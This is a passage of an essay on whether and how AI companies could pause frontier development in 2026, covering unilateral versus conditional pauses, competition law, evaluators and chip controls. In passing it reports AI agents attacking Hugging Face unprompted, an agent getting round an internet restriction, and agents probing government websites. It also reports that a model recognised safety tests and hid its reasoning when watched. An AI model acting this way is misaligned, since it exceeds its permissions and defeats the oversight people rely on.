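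A single company has much less room to slow down. In the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. Its American rivals can also advance without copying it. The commons comparison therefore fits competition between American companies better than competition between the United States and China.

Disagreement about the danger matters too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why he changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He now believes an extra year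 or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a complete stop. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and thinks developers can make it safe. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the harm from regulating too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating too little. She also thinks society is unlikely to forget to restart something so useful.

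If Amodei is right about safety, a company that carries on developing AI is not behaving like a herder who knowingly overgrazes. New evidence has already moved him towards restraint, as it would a laboratory that had misjudged the risks. Getting developers to slow down is therefore partly a problem of judgement, and incidents that they can all examine may help.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

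Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but a policy that took effect on 24 February dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had made a similar exception in 2025 with a safety framework that, as 80,000 Hours notes, allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

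The campaign StopTheRace.ai called a protest for 21 March to ask AI companies to promise to stop AI research if every other company in the world agreed to stop. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally accepted something like this in principle. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new policy contained no explicit commitment.

In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but it does not commit any company to slow down. It acknowledges that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman, hoped the statement would help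 establish common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI slowed down on its own. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, which had experienced less serious incidents, also paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

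OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to 80,000 Hours, testers had told the company that they could not tell whether the model was safe, partly because it recognised about half the time that it was being tested.

On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give embedded outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they could check safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

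Later that month OpenAI paused again. On 20 September an agent in a training run had got round a restriction on its internet access. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). (The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.)

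OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). By 19 November, only weeks after the planned release, the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue between the two countries, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’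 AI development* (2026). The channel and the accord may improve information and oversight, but neither limits the pace of AI development.

On 30 November Anthropic took a further step alone. It postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. It also began to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* points out that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. The company moved more than 100 employees from developing new abilities to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. (Alignment is the work of making AI do what people intend.)

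Of these steps, admitting evaluators is the one that most clearly spread from one company to another. It is also one of the least disruptive, because evaluators can work while development continues. Amodei explains such imitation by what he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in it.

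However, the commitment that companies copy may be weaker than the one that was promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes both companies' commitments but finds that neither gives evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Anthropic's six-week delay is a harder test of the race to the top, since any rival that matches it will lose time.

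### The dispute over stopping alone

Some people concerned about AI thought that companies should do much more than pause for a few weeks. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticised them in the autumn in *Against SURA* ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). As Mowshowitz quotes him, Alexander uses the term for the view that companies and countries that take the danger seriously should stop, and that employees who take it seriously should quit, even if they expect others to keep racing.

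Alexander's first choice is Plan A, a pause that everybody joins. He thinks it will probably not happen, so he also wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. Under Plan C, the companies most concerned about safety would build as large a lead as they could. When AI became really dangerous, they would pause together, use the time to make it safe, and release it just before less careful companies caught up. Nobody could carry out this plan if the concerned companies and employees had already left the field.

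He thinks a very good version of Plan C would work at least 90 per cent of the time. Oliver Habryka, another participant in the debate, thought it was wild to expect anyone to solve the alignment problem alone with a lead of six to twelve months. A lead of under a month, which CA23 expects, would leave even less time.

Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that people should prepare for both plans, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks a modest push to stop could help both plans. It might gain useful time, and employees who resign while raising the alarm draw attention to the danger. He also rejects the excuse that somebody else would build the technology anyway.

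In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) objects that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller experiments on new capabilities, and moves the staff to alignment and products instead of laying them off. It resumes if other companies do not follow, so it would risk a limited delay rather than its whole position.

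Let c be the cost of a trial pause that nobody follows, and G the net benefit if the others do follow. The trial is worthwhile when the chance of their following, q, satisfies

qG > (1 − q)c

or q > c/(G + c). If a shared pause is worth ten times the cost of a failed trial, the company needs only about a 9 per cent chance that its rivals will follow. If the two are equal, it needs 50 per cent. People who disagree about Irving's proposal may thus disagree about the danger of AI, which affects G, or about how rivals would react, which affects q.

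Irving also disputes that companies would agree to a conditional pause more easily than to an immediate one. To agree to stop if others stop, a company must promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, and companies seldom act on such evidence. His own plan requires a similar judgement when the company decides whether to resume, but by then it can see how its rivals responded to a real pause.

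In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticizes Plan C on different grounds. He argues that it amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist calls to win the race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side rush to build something dangerous before the bad side can. He applies a test that Alexander himself once used, asking what the world would be like if everyone behaved this way. The rule "race if you are the good side" fails this test because each side can sincerely believe it is the good side.

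Alexander replied that he had always preferred a mutual pause, and that failing to get one was no reason for the better side to surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying he would not ask Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace instead compares joining the AI race to a country racing to stockpile enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, so that it can seize power before a worse country does. He thinks a third party should punish both countries.

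The two sets of comparisons differ in whether the better side's own actions could cause the disaster. Suppose two developers are equally likely to win. The careful one would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it won, and the careless one a 40 per cent chance. With both in the race, the overall risk is 25 per cent. If the careful developer leaves and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 40 per cent, which supports Alexander's view. But the remaining developer might take more care with nobody close behind it, as teams in some of the race models do. If that brought its risk below 25 per cent, the careful developer's departure would reduce the overall risk.

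### The most careful developer

That calculation relies on the careful developer's belief that its own risk is only 10 per cent. If its true risk were 30 per cent, the average risk with both in the race would be 35 per cent, and the remaining developer would need to become only slightly more careful for it to be better that the other leave.

A developer's estimate of how careful it is will be noisy, and the unilateralist's curse is a reason to distrust the most favourable of these estimates. Suppose five developers are equally careful, but each estimates its advantage over the others with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one believes it is ahead by more than one standard deviation is 57.8 per cent, the same as the chance that one of the five laboratories publishes. On average, the highest of the five estimates is too high by 1.16. If such beliefs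 persuade people to found AI companies or stay in the race, the field will fill with developers who overrate themselves.

A developer's belief that it is more careful than its rivals can still be right. If the typical difference in care between two developers is as large as the typical error in their self-assessments, the one that rates itself higher will be the more careful one three times out of four. Outsiders can also look at what each developer has done. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, accepts that its models are less misaligned than OpenAI's and that the company has probably improved its competitors' practices.

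The record is mixed, however. In October the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed reasons to doubt Anthropic's caution, including that it dropped its promise to pause and spends heavily on automating AI research. Amodei replied with a list of cautious decisions, including delaying Mythos, filtering strictly against biological misuse and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these decisions cost the company a good deal, but thinks that circumstances forced some of them.

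A developer can also be more careful than others and still not be careful enough. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or why the company would notice in time if it could not. A developer that wanted to correct for self-selection could have outsiders judge whether it can build AI safely, and agree beforehand to accept their judgement.

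Anthropic's case for staying near the front also depends on how much influence a follower has. *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, said on 29 September that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei is less absolute in his November essay. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company but still works to some extent for others, and he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If followers keep much of their influence, a careful developer gives up less by slowing down.

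### What a conditional pause needs

OpenAI and Anthropic tied their 2026 pauses to their own safety work, not to what other companies did. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and Anthropic will decide in January based on its own progress on safety. These pauses therefore provide no evidence about whether a conditional commitment between AI companies would last.

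Companies would first have to agree on what counts as pausing. In the Astral Codex Ten dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, one speaker keeps mistaking a mutual pause for a unilateral one, and the supporter also has to explain that a pause on training new models would leave existing chatbots running. People who understand this could still disagree about whether a pause should cover only the largest training runs or all research on new capabilities. If it covers too little, a company can comply and still advance by other means.

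Irving would let the first company define its own pause in terms of its existing teams and projects, then adjust the definition as others joined. That makes a pause easier to start, but rivals could choose narrower definitions. Amodei prefers a system of checkpoints, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before developing it further or deploying it.

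A pause meant to solve a tragedy of the commons can also fail through the unilateralist's curse if any company may resume after an alleged breach. Suppose five companies pause for six months and evaluators report on each of them every month, making 30 reports. If each report has an independent one-in-twenty chance of wrongly alleging a breach, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79 per cent. The most suspicious company could then resume, and if the others followed, its judgement would end the pause for everyone.

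Companies could require two independent evaluators to agree before anyone resumed. If the evaluators' errors were independent, that would cut the chance of a false alarm over the six months to about 7 per cent. But the companies would also miss more real breaches. If each evaluator detected 80 per cent of these, both would detect only 64 per cent.

The March protesters asked every company to agree before any of them stopped, which produces the spoiler case instead. One company can prevent the pause by refusing, whether it thinks the danger is small or hopes to gain from the race. Irving's plan avoids this by having one company stop first, although that company still has to choose how many rivals must follow for the trial to count as a success.

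Competition law also makes joint restraint difficult, because rivals that agree to delay their products may look like a cartel, even if they do it for safety. Amodei thinks governments may have to arrange discussions between companies and grant limited exemptions. A company can normally slow down alone without an exemption, but a public offer to stop if a competitor stops is less clearly legal. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, over remarks on an investors' call that invited a rival to end a price war. An AI company could reply that it wanted to prevent a disaster, not raise prices, but its lawyers might still advise against making the offer.

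Legislation could bind all the companies in a country at once, so they would not need to reach an agreement. Amodei's proposals for American law include a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a model could help to build its successor, and power for regulators to block models whose safeguards did not match their abilities. Obeying such a law would not put a company behind its domestic rivals. Amodei opposes using the law to weaken companies' liability for harm, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability is necessary but not enough alone.

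### Checking what others do

Embedded evaluators are the main attempt so far to show rivals and the public what a company is doing. In October Anthropic agreed to independent evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI's abilities and risks. According to UNN, a METR study published in November found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Outsiders can evidently measure something about the pace of work inside a company, and a pause would require such measurement.

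A developer's rivals could check that it had waited 14 days if they had access to its computer records. They would find it harder to confirm that its model is safe, because the model may recognise the safety tests. Astra often recognised tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when someone told it that people were reading it. A rule about time or computing power may therefore be easier to enforce than one that demands proof of safety, even though safety is what matters.

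Evaluators also need to be free to report what they find. Under Amodei's proposal they could publish independently, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. If a company could narrow their access whenever it had something sensitive to hide, a favourable report would give its rivals little reason to keep their own promises.

Verification between countries has to work without the cooperation of the company being checked. Amodei warns that an authoritarian government might agree to limits and secretly break them. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that in early October more than two dozen researchers proposed controlling the chips instead. Manufacturers would switch from chips that can train frontier models to inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but lack some of the operations needed for training. The researchers suggest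 a pause of about ten years.

Like the rule on cows in Törbel, this would limit something that others can count. Governments may find it easier to monitor a few chip manufacturers than every laboratory experiment. The researchers think enforcement is feasible because a few companies dominate much of the supply chain. The chips could also block unapproved models. This would restrict open weights as well as training, and would give whoever approved the models the kind of power that Naam fears.

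If chip production ended, companies would still have the training chips they already own. Governments would have to find and supervise the data centres that hold them, but the American and Chinese governments have so far declined even to slow AI through regulation.
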